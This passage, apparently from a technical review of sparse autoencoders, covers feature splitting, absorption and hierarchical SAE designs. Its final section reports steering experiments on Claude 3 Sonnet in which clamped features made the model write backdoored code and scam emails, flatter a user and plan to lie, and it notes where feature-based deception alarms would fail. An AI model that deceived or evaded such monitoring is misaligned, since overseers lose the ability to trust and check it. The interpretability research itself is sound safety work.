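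Peng and colleagues found this pattern in features for words beginning with "a". The table shows how often a feature in the Gemini dictionaries was active on examples with each two-letter prefix.

| Dictionary | Feature | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | "a" | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
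| 131,072 | "a" | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the middle dictionary, the broad feature was inactive on most "ab", "ap" and "as" examples, an instance of feature absorption. In the largest dictionary, the broad feature was active on nearly all of them again, and the narrow features remained. A reader who compared only the first two dictionaries would have concluded that the label "words beginning with a" was obsolete.

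The dictionaries also differed in their limit on active features, which was 32 in the small ones, 64 in the middle sizes and 128 in the two largest. When the researchers raised the limit in the small dictionaries to 128, the dip disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from limits that are too tight. If so, loosening the limit is a better first step towards stable parents than training a larger dictionary.

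The largest dictionaries were also best on average at recovering features at every level of three known hierarchies, for prefixes, places and species. Peng and colleagues looked at which features were active together and found 114,762 parent-child pairs of features in the largest Gemini dictionary. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

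The theory also gives a reason why some features in small dictionaries are hard to label. One feature in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. In the largest dictionary, each of these has its own feature. The feature in the small dictionary is already a family, and it is hard to label because its members have little in common except a word.

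### What becomes of grouping by angle?

In the pet example, the dog and cat features of the two-feature dictionary have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain the pet atom. In the three-feature dictionary, their cosine is zero. If this happens in real dictionaries, the angles that reveal a family in a medium-sized dictionary will disappear in a larger one.

Peng and colleagues found evidence of this among the Gemini prefix features. The median cosine over 231 pairs was 0.144 in the dictionary with about 32,000 features and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. Gemini embeddings have 3,072 dimensions, and cosines between random directions in a space of that size typically differ from zero by about 0.018. The first median is therefore far above chance, while the second is no higher than expected for unrelated features.

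A cut-off of 0.5, like the one used on Mistral 7B, would miss most of these pairs in either dictionary. A nearest-neighbour method might still find the family in the smaller dictionary, but it would have almost no information to use in the larger one. Co-activation between siblings would not help either, since a word can't begin with both "ab" and "as". Conditional activation would help, because the "a" feature is active on nearly all the examples that activate its children.

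Parent and child features can even point partly away from each other. In the pet example, the dog direction could be (−0.5, 1, 0) instead of (0, 1, 0). The text (1, 1, 0) is then 1.5 times the pet direction plus the dog direction. The same features are active on the same texts, but the cosine between pet and dog is now about −0.45. Activity is therefore a better guide to nesting than direction is.

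It is too early to give up grouping by angle in language models. The two Gemini dictionaries had different limits on active features, so the looser limit, as well as size, may have lowered the cosine. Peng and colleagues predict that the neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet exist because the sparsity penalty was too high. However, they studied embedding models, not the internal layers of chat models, and they name internal layers as a next step.

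Bricken and colleagues suggest another explanation for the neighbourhoods, which is that related features have similar directions because they have similar effects on the next token. If they are right, the angles between features in a language model's families could stay small however large the dictionary becomes. The explanation may not apply to embedding models, which don't have to predict the next token from their final vector.

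### Why splitting may never stop

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a less hopeful conclusion about parent features. He studies the best possible solution under a penalty on total activation, like the one Templeton and colleagues used, and derives a condition that every pair of features must meet. For a parent $p$ and a child $c$, it requires that

$$-\cos(\mathbf{d}_p, \mathbf{d}_c)\ \text{lies in the range of}\ \frac{f_c - \bar{f}_c}{\bar{f}_c}\ \text{on inputs where}\ f_p = 0$$

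Here $f_p$ and $f_c$ are the activations of the two features and $\bar{f}_c$ is the child's average activation. If the features are independent, the child is sometimes inactive and sometimes strongly active while the parent is off, so the range is wide and almost any angle is allowed. But a true child is never active without its parent, so the fraction is always −1. The cosine would then have to be 1, and the two features would point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a strict hierarchy.

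Splitting and absorption both solve this problem by making the features mutually exclusive. In splitting, the parent disappears and its children divide up its inputs, while in absorption the parent stays but covers only the inputs that no child covers. On this account, a missing parent is not evidence that the model lacks the broad concept, because the training objective would remove the parent anyway.

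The same penalty also encourages endless splitting, because a single narrow feature incurs a smaller penalty than several broad ones. A dictionary with enough room can lower the penalty by giving every distinct direction in the data its own feature. Dorrell proves that this is optimal for extremely wide dictionaries, far larger than anyone would train. In such a dictionary, each label would describe little more than one kind of example.

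He tested the pairwise condition on a GPT-2 dictionary and found no violations among about 14 million pairs when he used the same kind of text as the dictionary's training data. He did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for instance, a feature for French loan words was active nearly everywhere, including wherever a certain grammatical feature was active. A hierarchy built from one collection of texts may therefore not hold in another.

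The accounts by Dorrell and by Peng and colleagues differ mainly in what they assume about sparsity. The dictionaries in the atomic theory limit the number of active features but don't penalize how strongly each one activates. Once the limit is loose enough, using both a pet and a dog feature adds no penalty, so the parent feature can return. Under a penalty on total activation, combining the two always reduces the penalty. Dorrell's condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it describes ideal solutions that a real encoder may not reach. The atomic theory assumes that atoms exist, which nobody has established for language models.

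### What can a label carry over?

How much of an old label remains useful depends on how the old and new features are related.

| Relation between the dictionaries | Use of the old label |
|---|---|
| One close match in direction and activity | Keep it for the new feature after scoring it again |
| Several narrower features replace one | Use it as the coarse label of the new family |
| A new feature combines several old ones | Join the old labels to make a first draft |
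| Different features cover the same space | Try a label for the whole group |
| A new feature has no close match | Write a new label |

The first row needs a new score because two features can point in similar directions but be active on different examples. The "a" feature in the 2,048-feature dictionary pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the one in the largest dictionary, but it was inactive on most of the examples where the larger dictionary's feature was active.

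When a feature splits, its label will suit the new family only if the family is active on about the same text. A researcher can check this by running both dictionaries on the same passages. Suppose the old San Francisco feature is active on 1,000 passages, and at least one of its eleven successors is active on 950 of them, or 95%. If the successors are also active on 400 other passages, those make up about 30% of the family's total. The researcher should read some of those 400 before keeping the label, because they may be about earthquakes or California in general.

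Even if the old label fits, each of the eleven successors needs its own label when the differences between them matter. Carrying labels over also saves little work on a large dictionary. If about 2,900 labels from a 4,096-feature dictionary still fit, a dictionary of 131,072 features has about 128,000 left to label.

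## Can a broad feature stand for the narrower ones beneath it?

If a family has a parent feature, the easiest way to use the family is to watch the parent and ignore the children. This works only if the parent is active whenever one of its children is. In an ordinary SAE it often isn't, because keeping the parent inactive on some inputs makes the code sparser. Several groups have tried to fix this by building a hierarchy into the SAE's training, with mixed results.

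### A feature for S that misses "short"

*A is for Absorption* tests SAE features on a question with a known answer, which letter a word begins with. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan" with the letter T, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activations at the new word and used 80% of the words to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a direction in the activations for each letter. For each letter, they picked the SAE feature whose encoder weights were closest to the probe's direction, and tested the probe and the features on the remaining words.

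The probe did better than the features of every dictionary. In the sparsest dictionaries, the letter features were seldom active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In less sparse dictionaries, they missed fewer of the right words but were active on more of the wrong ones.

One dictionary for layer 3 has about 16,000 features, with an average of 59 active at once. Its feature 6510 looks like a good detector of words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead.

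The researchers used two interventions to test whether feature 1085 also supplies the first letter. Setting it to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, and no other feature had a comparable effect. When they removed only the part of the feature along the probe's S direction and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared. The feature for "short" therefore also carries the information that the word begins with S. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other words, so it contributes about as much of the S direction.

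Some splitting does no such harm. In a dictionary for layer 0, one feature responds to words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another to words beginning with a capital "L". A reader who finds both can detect every word that begins with the letter.

To measure how common absorption is, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the features for that letter were inactive. They counted a case only if one other feature pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and had a much larger effect on the answer than any other. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and some they trained on two other small models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out cases where several features share the absorption or where the parent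 is weakly active. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the letter to the position where it writes the answer.

### Counting active features

A small example shows why training leads to absorption. Suppose a text has 1,000 words, 250 of which begin with S, including 50 occurrences of "short". Each word has an activation vector of two numbers. The first is 1 if the word begins with S, the second is 1 if the word is "short", and each is 0 otherwise. The vector is (1, 1) for "short", (1, 0) for other S words and (0, 0) for the rest.

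| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "starts with S" feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of the "short" feature | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Features active on each "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Features active on each other S word | 1 | 1 |
| Total over the 1,000 words | 300 | 250 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, but absorption saves one activation each time "short" occurs. *A is for Absorption* proves a more general version, in which absorption can be partial. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of inputs with both parent and child, $p_{10}$ the share with the parent alone, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The average total activation of the two features is

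$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

In the example, $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20, so the total falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. The reconstruction stays perfect throughout, so any penalty on activation favours more absorption. The formula doesn't account for the greater length of the direction (1, 1). If the SAE had to use directions of length 1, the "short" feature would need an activation of 1.41 instead of 1, still less than the 2 needed without absorption.

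The researchers confirmed this by training small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them all. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the SAE's feature for the parent became inactive whenever the child was present. Absorption also occurred in a larger simulation with an SAE that limited the number of active features but did not penalize their strength. Under such a limit, absorption allows another feature to be active, which can reduce the reconstruction error.

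Absorption was only partial when the strength of the parent concept varied. The parent's feature had an activation of 1.00 with the child absent and 0.22 with the child present, and in the latter case it dropped to zero when the parent concept was at three-quarters of its usual strength. A reader would probably take 0.22 as weak evidence for the parent concept, although the concept was fully present. Some absorption also occurred when the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, so loose hierarchies have the problem too.

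### A correct label with gaps

In the example, the label "starts with S" is true of every word that activates the parent. But the parent is active on only 200 of the 250 S words, so using it to find S words would miss a fifth of them. The misses occur where the dictionary has a more specific feature, so the parent can be reliable on rare S words but useless for a common one.

A detection test would probably not find the gaps. Suppose a tester draws 100 words that activate the parent and 100 that do not. About six of the second hundred would be "short", and a judge who followed the label would get those wrong and score 0.97. A single word is usually much rarer in real text. If the absorbed word made up one in 10,000 words, about 1% of random 100-word samples would contain it.

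Absorption can also hide a child from methods that build families after training. If the parent and the "short" feature are never active together, a hierarchy based on co-activation would leave the child out. Comparing decoder directions would reveal the link in the invented example, where the cosine between the two features is 0.71. But the real "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S direction, well below the cut-offs researchers use for clustering, so that method would miss it too. Readers could not tell from the resulting family that a member was missing.

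Intervening on a parent feature can also fail on some words. The researchers tried to change the letter the model named by switching off the feature for the correct letter and switching on the feature for another. This worked fairly well on average in the best dictionaries for layers 7 to 9, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, because switching off a parent does nothing on a word where it was already inactive.

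### Nested dictionaries and nested sparsity

The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima, Karvonen and Nanda introduced in 2025, takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. It puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the input alone, then the first few hundred, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

$$\sum_{m \in M} \Big\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|^2$$

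Here $M$ is the list of dictionary sizes. Grandien and colleagues tested a version with sizes 96, 288, 672, 1,440, 2,976 and 6,144.

Suppose the "starts with S" feature is among the first 96 and the "short" feature comes later. On the word "short", with the vector (1, 1), the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the S feature is active and 2 if it is not. Leaving the parent inactive therefore makes the reconstruction worse, which it did not do in the ordinary SAE. The full dictionary can then remove the remaining error by adding the direction (0, 1).

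*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for Matryoshka SAEs. They reduced splitting, absorption and the merging of separate concepts into one feature, such as "red triangle". On artificial data with a known hierarchy, they recovered both parents and children without absorption. But a Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which features belong together. The order of its features shows only that some are likely to be broader than others, so a researcher still has to find the families after training.

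A variant by Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek nests the sparsity limits instead. It uses the same dictionary to reconstruct each input several times, first with the 64 most active features, then with 128, and eventually with all of them. Absorption reduces the number of active features needed, which helps when only 64 are allowed but matters little at the looser limits.

### A small SAE for each broad feature

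Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the hierarchy into the SAE's structure. They start from earlier evidence that a language model represents a category such as dogs with a direction for dogs in general and a small space in which the breeds differ. The representation of a corgi is then the dog direction plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

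Their SAE has a top level of broad features, each with its own small SAE, called an expert. If $T$ is the set of active broad features, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j \in T}\Big(z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + U_j\,\text{SAE}_j(V_j\,\mathbf{x})\Big)$$

where $z_j$ is the activation of broad feature $j$. The matrix $V_j$ maps the activation vector into the small space for that feature, and $U_j$ maps the result back. Each expert keeps only its most active child. The experts of inactive parents do not run at all, so a child can never be active without its parent.

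This also reduces computation. The version that Grandien and colleagues tested has 361 parents with 16 children each, and 32 parents are active on each input. The program therefore computes activations for only 512 of the 5,776 children.

Muchane and colleagues trained their SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected as the model processed Wikipedia articles in several languages. The new design reconstructed the vectors more accurately than a standard SAE at several sizes. One parent feature, for marriage, is active on the Hindi word "Shaadi" as well as on English words, and its children include one for divorce and one for engagements.

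The fixed structure is also a limitation. Every parent has the same number of children, even though categories differ in size (there are seven days of the week but hundreds of dog breeds). Each active parent also has exactly one active child, even when the token fits two of the children or none of them.

### A forest across dictionary sizes

Feature splitting is usually a nuisance, but Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, use it to build a hierarchy. They trained four dictionaries for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each feature in a larger dictionary can have one parent in the next smaller one, and the result is a forest of separate trees. To tie the levels together, they added a penalty for each parent $p$ with children $C(p)$:

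$$\Big\|f_p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_p - \sum_{c \in C(p)} f_c(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_c\Big\|^2$$

The penalty is zero when the parent adds exactly the same vector to the reconstruction as its children do together. During training, the program also replaces a random 5% of features with the sum of their children, which works only if the two are nearly interchangeable. Every 5,000 steps, it reassigns each child to the candidate parent with the most similar encoder weights, except that it leaves the 20% of features with the weakest matches without a parent.

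In Muchane and colleagues' design, a child adds detail to its parent, and reconstructing the input requires both. In the forest, the children replace the parent, so a reader can choose one dictionary size and treat it as a complete description at that level of detail, much as Bricken and colleagues proposed in 2023.

One tree begins with a feature for time. Its children include a feature for days and another for longer periods. The feature for days divides into features for words such as "today", the word "day" itself, and parts of the day such as "morning".

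Luo and colleagues tested whether parents summarise their children by predicting that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was, and counting the wrong predictions. The average count was 21.3 with the full method, 22.2 without the random replacements and 29.7 without the penalty, so the penalty reduced errors more than the random replacements did. They also compared each dictionary with a separately trained SAE of the same size. The scores below come from a standard absorption benchmark, where a higher score means less absorption.

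| Features | In the forest | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| 4,096 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| 8,192 | 0.951 | 0.901 |
| 16,384 | 0.922 | 0.844 |

The forest clearly reduced absorption in the large dictionaries but made little difference in the small ones. The interpretability of single features stayed about the same. But a feature can't have more than one parent, and Luo and colleagues warn that an active child doesn't guarantee an active parent and that their labels simplify what the features respond to.

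### When activity links the wrong features

Cao and colleagues point out that a parent can be active on every input that activates a child and still be unrelated to it. Very common features are the obvious case. One feature in their SAEs is active on about 20% of all tokens and has no recognisable meaning, yet it counts as the parent of many narrower features.

Less common features can mislead in the same way. Feature 1343 responds mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but it is also weakly active on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", so a feature for those political words looks like a child of feature 1343. Ignoring weak activations would remove this error, but it could also remove true parents that are weakly active because of partial absorption.

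Cao and colleagues add a second condition, which concerns direction. They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens that activate the child, and take the probe's direction $\mathbf{d}^*_c$ as the true direction of the child's concept. A pair then gets the score

$$S(p,c) = \min\big(\mathbf{d}^*_c \cdot \mathbf{d}_c,\ \mathbf{d}^*_c \cdot \mathbf{d}_p\big)$$

which is high only if both decoder directions point towards the concept. For example, suppose a vector's three numbers stand for time, mornings and politics. The parent's direction is (1, 0, 0), and a child for mornings has the direction (0, 1, 0). If the true direction for words about mornings is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the two products are 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 0.6. For a political child whose own direction and true direction are both (0, 0, 1), the product with the parent is zero, and so is the score.

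Comparing directions is not enough to identify a feature's parent. When Cao and colleagues trained a probe for a feature that responds to "Monday", a feature for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe slightly better than the time feature did. But the prefix feature is not active across the uses of the time words, which rules it out as a general parent.

### Tree SAE

The Tree SAE applies both conditions during training. It divides the features into levels and assigns each feature below the top to a parent, though some attach directly to the root and so have no real parent. A gate sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. Each level, together with all the levels above it, must also reconstruct the input as well as it can.

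The parent's reliability depends on the reconstruction error as well as the gate. If the "starts with S" feature were inactive on "short", the gate would switch off the "short" feature too, and the dictionary would not represent the word at all. The reconstruction error would then be large, so training to reduce it tends to keep the parent active.

The number of children varies from parent to parent. Every few thousand steps, the program adds up the reconstruction error on the inputs where each parent is active, and moves dead children to the parents with the most error per child. If two parents have total errors of 12 and 6 and there are three children to share, the first parent gets two and the second gets one, which makes the error 6 per child. This avoids the fixed family size of Muchane and colleagues' design.

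Cao and colleagues trained SAEs with about 24,000 features on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. They sampled 100 parent features from each SAE and counted the parent-child pairs in which both features were among the five that best matched the child's probe. The Tree SAE had substantially more such pairs than Matryoshka, matching pursuit or ordinary SAEs. Its absorption was about as low as that of the Matryoshka SAEs. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they did not duplicate each other.

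The comparison of pairs somewhat favours the Tree SAE, because Cao and colleagues designed both the test and the SAE to satisfy it. They report that the Tree SAE has more dead features than other SAEs, which they attribute to its rigid structure. Some parents and children in the finished tree still don't belong together.

### What should a feature hierarchy do?

The studies of these designs used different tests, which makes their results hard to compare. Grandien and colleagues therefore drew up a common list of requirements:

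| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each feature matches something a person can recognise |
| Abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | The children of one parent resemble each other |
| Activation implication | If a child is active, its parent is active |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, the parent is usually at least as strong |
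| Frequent refinement | An active parent usually has an active child |
| Conditional correlation | The parent is stronger on inputs where its children are stronger |

Three of these have simple formulas. Let $a_p$ and $a_c$ be the activations of a parent and a child, and let $A_p$ and $A_c$ be 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it is not. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{implication}(p,c) &= P(A_p = 1 \mid A_c = 1)\\
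\text{dominance}(p,c) &= P(a_p \ge a_c \mid A_p = 1,\ A_c = 1)\\
\text{refinement}(p) &= P\Big(\textstyle\sum_{c \in C(p)} A_c \ge 1 \,\Big|\, A_p = 1\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

The invented activations below are for a parent feature for tennis with two children.

| Picture | Tennis | Tennis racket | Tennis serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
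| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The racket feature is active on four pictures and the tennis feature on three of those, so implication is 0.75. Both are active on pictures 1 to 3, but the tennis feature is stronger only on picture 1, so dominance is 0.33. The tennis feature is active on five pictures, four of which also activate at least one of its child features, so refinement is 0.8.

Picture 4 shows hard absorption, because the parent is inactive. In pictures 2 and 3, the parent is still active but gets weaker as the racket feature gets stronger, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Conditional correlation measures this by ranking the pictures that activate a child, once by the parent's activation and once by the strongest child's. Here the two rankings are exact opposites, so the correlation is −1. The partial absorption in the 2024 simulations is closely related.

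None of the activity requirements has to hold on every input. Grandien and colleagues give the example that a model may reasonably be more confident that it sees an egg than that the egg is related to chickens. Dominance also compares the activations of two features, so it makes sense only if they are on a similar scale. Conditional correlation uses ranks, so it avoids that problem.

### Mostly two levels

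All of Grandien and colleagues' data were images, so the results may not apply to language models. In the main experiments, they used 500,000 captioned pictures from the web to build the hierarchies and another 500,000 to test them. They trained the SAEs on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and on the internal activity of Gemma 4 E2B as it processed pictures. The six designs included both Matryoshka versions and Muchane and colleagues' design, but not the forest or the Tree SAE.

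Only Muchane and colleagues' design has a built-in hierarchy. For the others, the researchers linked two features as parent and child if the parent was active on at least 90% of the child's activity, weighted by strength. High implication scores for those designs therefore result from how the researchers built the hierarchy, so the other measures are more informative. The table shows the hierarchies for CLIP.

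| Design | Features in the hierarchy | Average children per parent | Features at the third level or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 2,120 | 13.4 | 80 |
| Separate sparsity penalties for groups of features | 974 | 15.8 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 17.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 4.5 | 1,147 |
| Top level with experts | 6,137 | 16.0 | 0 |

The sixth design, matching pursuit, produced no hierarchy for CLIP. It selects features one at a time, each to account for what the previous ones missed, so similar features are rarely active together.

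Only nested sparsity gave many features below the second level. One of its hierarchies has a feature for birds, with chickens below it and roosters, hens and eggs below those. Angels also appear under birds, presumably because of the wings. But some of the extra depth may be repetition, since about 1,700 of the features in this SAE had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling. Features became clearly more specific from the first level to the second, but changed little in specificity after that.

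### Hierarchies without meaning

Grandien and colleagues' measure of abstractness is based on how alike each feature's pictures are. In ImageNet, a collection of pictures with a human-made hierarchy, it put 94% of the pairs in the right order, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the measure works on categories that make sense.

The ordinary SAE scored well on this test. Nested dictionaries scored close to chance, and Muchane and colleagues' design scored close to zero, meaning nearly all of its children looked broader than their parents. However, a feature looks broad under this measure whenever its pictures have little in common, even if it has no meaning. One parent in the design was active on kitchens and living rooms, but the top pictures for one of its children had nothing recognisable in common, so the hierarchy was not simply reversed.

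This result conflicts with the marriage example and with Muchane and colleagues' conclusion that their design learns a meaningful hierarchy. The results may differ because one study used text and the other used pictures. Requiring one child to be active whenever its parent is active could also produce children with no clear meaning. Either way, a perfect implication score is poor evidence for a label when the design guarantees that score.

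The "pool" hierarchy from the nested-sparsity SAE has a different fault. Its "pool" feature joined swimming pools with billiards, which the SAE divided into two further groups. Its features are easy to recognise. The links between them would pass a test of activity, and a person who checked only one branch might also accept them. The label is as much at fault as the hierarchy, since "things called pool" would be accurate.

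Other parents had no such explanation. A program had named one of them "asheville", after the American city, but it was mainly active on birds in flight. Its children covered the moon, plants and birds.

### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues found soft absorption in every design for which they could build a hierarchy. On average, parents were somewhat stronger when their children were stronger, but each SAE had many parents that were weaker when their children were stronger. The Matryoshka designs reduced hard absorption but did not solve this problem. Muchane and colleagues' design rules out hard absorption between a parent and its own children, but their strengths were still poorly correlated.

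A reader who only checks whether a parent is active will not notice soft absorption, but it matters when someone sets a threshold or sorts examples by strength. In the tennis example, an alarm that required a tennis activation of at least 5 would miss pictures 2 and 3, which have clearly visible rackets. The parent's strongest examples would be pictures 6 and 1, so someone who labelled the parent from those would learn little about rackets. A threshold of 5 on the highest activation in the family, parent or child, would catch all six pictures.

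In the ordinary SAE, an active parent often had no active child. In the nested-sparsity SAE, this was common at the top level and rarer further down. On such inputs, a reader has only the parent's label and can't get a more precise one from the children.

### Is an imposed hierarchy necessary?

Some evidence suggests that a large dictionary with a suitable sparsity limit doesn't need a built-in hierarchy. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, a broad feature for words beginning with "a" missed some of those words in smaller dictionaries but covered them again in the largest one. A looser sparsity limit also prevented these gaps in the smaller dictionaries. Grandien and colleagues' ordinary SAE also produced a hierarchy with sensible parents and children, although the hierarchy covered only about a third of the features. If parent features appear without a built-in hierarchy, imposing one may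 only add dead or meaningless features.

*A is for Absorption* concludes instead that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE is not enough to prevent absorption. One reason, according to its proof, is that a penalty on total activation rewards absorption whatever the size of the dictionary. Allowing more active features could still help in SAEs that limit only their number.

The experiments don't settle the question, because they changed different things. Peng and colleagues raised the limit on active features along with the size of the dictionary, whereas Luo and colleagues kept it at about 50 as their dictionaries grew. That choice may partly explain why absorption increased in Luo and colleagues' separately trained SAEs. Peng and colleagues also studied embeddings of whole texts, while the other two studies used the internal layers of language models.

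Judging by the first-letter experiments, loosening the limit would give a label such as "starts with S" fewer gaps but more false alarms, and the best limit differed from letter to letter. Still, Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents could be more useful than a sparser one without them. They also propose fixing only the top levels of a hierarchy during training and finding the lower ones afterwards, which would make the broad features dependable while letting the data determine the narrow ones.

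## Which safety-relevant distinctions survive a coarse label, and which are lost?

Even when a family has a reliable parent feature and a label that fits every member, the label can omit what a safety reviewer needs to know. Most family labels name a topic, such as "deception" or "biology", because the members usually share a topic. The reviewer often wants other information, such as whether the model is reading about a scam, refusing to help with one or writing one.

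The table lists seven distinctions, each with a pair of features. Evidence is direct if it comes from tests of whole families and their labels, and inferred if the effect of a shared label is a conclusion from studies of single features only. In several pairs, the two features come from dictionaries of different sizes, so a clustering program might not put them in one family.

| Distinction | Pair of features | Does a topical label keep them apart? | Evidence |
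|---|---|---|---|
| Broad subject | Scam emails; biological weapons | Usually | Direct, but from scientific topics |
| Text about deception, or a model deceiving | Treacherous turns; secrecy | No | Inferred from steering |
| Recognising harm, producing it or refusing | General harm; scam emails | Not if the label is "harmful content" | Inferred from steering and attribution |
| Flawed code, or talk about security | Code errors; backdoors | Sometimes | Inferred from steering |
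| Fiction or sarcasm, or sincere intent | Sarcastic praise; sycophantic praise | No | Inferred from activating texts and steering |
| Ordinary or hazardous biology | Immunology; biological weapons | Only if the label is narrow | Inferred from activating texts |
| Readable encoded text, or other encoded data | Two Base64 features | No | Inferred from decoded examples |

### Safety features in Claude 3 Sonnet

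Most of these features come from the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. Templeton and colleagues searched their dictionaries for features that might matter for safety, usually by giving the model a prompt on a subject and reading the machine-written labels of the most active features. Many of those features responded to punctuation or particular words, so they often used several prompts and kept only the features that were active on all of them and inactive on contrasting prompts.

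They then steered the model by clamping features, which means holding a feature's activation at a chosen value while the model writes.

| Category | Clamped feature | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities | Wrote code with a buffer overflow and failed to free memory |
| Unsafe code | Backdoors | Wrote a backdoor that opened a network port |
| Bias | Hatred and slurs | Alternated between racist text and condemning itself for it |
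| Sycophancy | Sycophantic praise | Lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Deception and power-seeking | Secrecy | Planned, in its private notes, to lie to the user |
| Criminal or dangerous content | Scam emails | Wrote a scam email, which it normally would not do |

In these interventions, the researchers clamped the features for vulnerabilities, praise and secrecy at five times their highest observed activation, and the feature for hatred at twenty times.

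Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding much from the existence of such features. A model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying to anyone. They expected to find these features because the training text is full of betrayals, flatterers and killer robots. Steering adds evidence that a feature can cause a behaviour, but it doesn't show that the feature does so in normal use. With the hatred feature, for example, the researchers forced the model to do something it had been trained to resist. They consider it more important to learn when the features are active, and say their study doesn't show that any of them are useful for safety.

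As with single features, a family labelled "deception" in a catalogue of the dictionary is evidence only that the model represents the topic, as any model trained on novels does.

### Broad subject

Topical labels are best at separating subjects. A reader would not confuse a family about scam emails with one about biological weapons. The scores for O'Neill and colleagues' family labels are direct evidence that such labels convey a subject, but only in astrophysics and computer science.

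Some safety-relevant features also span more than one subject. The backdoor feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on discussions of software backdoors and on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. The label "software security" would be too narrow for it, and people looking for features related to covert surveillance might miss it if features were sorted into families by label.

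### Text about deception and a model that deceives

The treacherous-turn feature activates on text about people or companies that betray others' trust once they have what they want, such as a website that adds advertising after it becomes dominant. The secrecy feature activates on text about covert missions and anonymous donations. The label "deception and secrecy" would fit both, but neither feature's examples show whether the model itself is being honest. The dictionaries were trained on text that included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users.

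Even if the two labels are read separately, the distinction between a topic and a behaviour can be lost, because a single feature can cover both. The secrecy feature responds to stories about secrets, and when the researchers clamped it, the model planned to keep a secret. To recover the distinction, a reader would need to know where the feature was active, for example on the user's message or on the model's own plan, and what happened when somebody changed its activity.

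The most relevant feature may also be in a different family. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although its architecture doesn't allow this. Just before the final answer, a feature for internal conflict was active, which in ordinary text responds to people facing a dilemma. When they clamped this feature at twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and wrote that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also led to an accurate answer.

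A reviewer who opened only the deception family would probably have missed the internal-conflict feature. But the evidence comes from one prompt, and turning the feature up made the model more honest, so its activity would be a poor general test for lying.

Questions about the model itself raise a similar problem. When the researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, the active features included ones for destructive AI, entrapment and ghosts. They point out that a model might use a feature for harmful AI while explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless. An alarm based on a "dangerous AI" family would go off in that harmless case as well as in a worrying one.

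### Recognising harm, producing it and refusing

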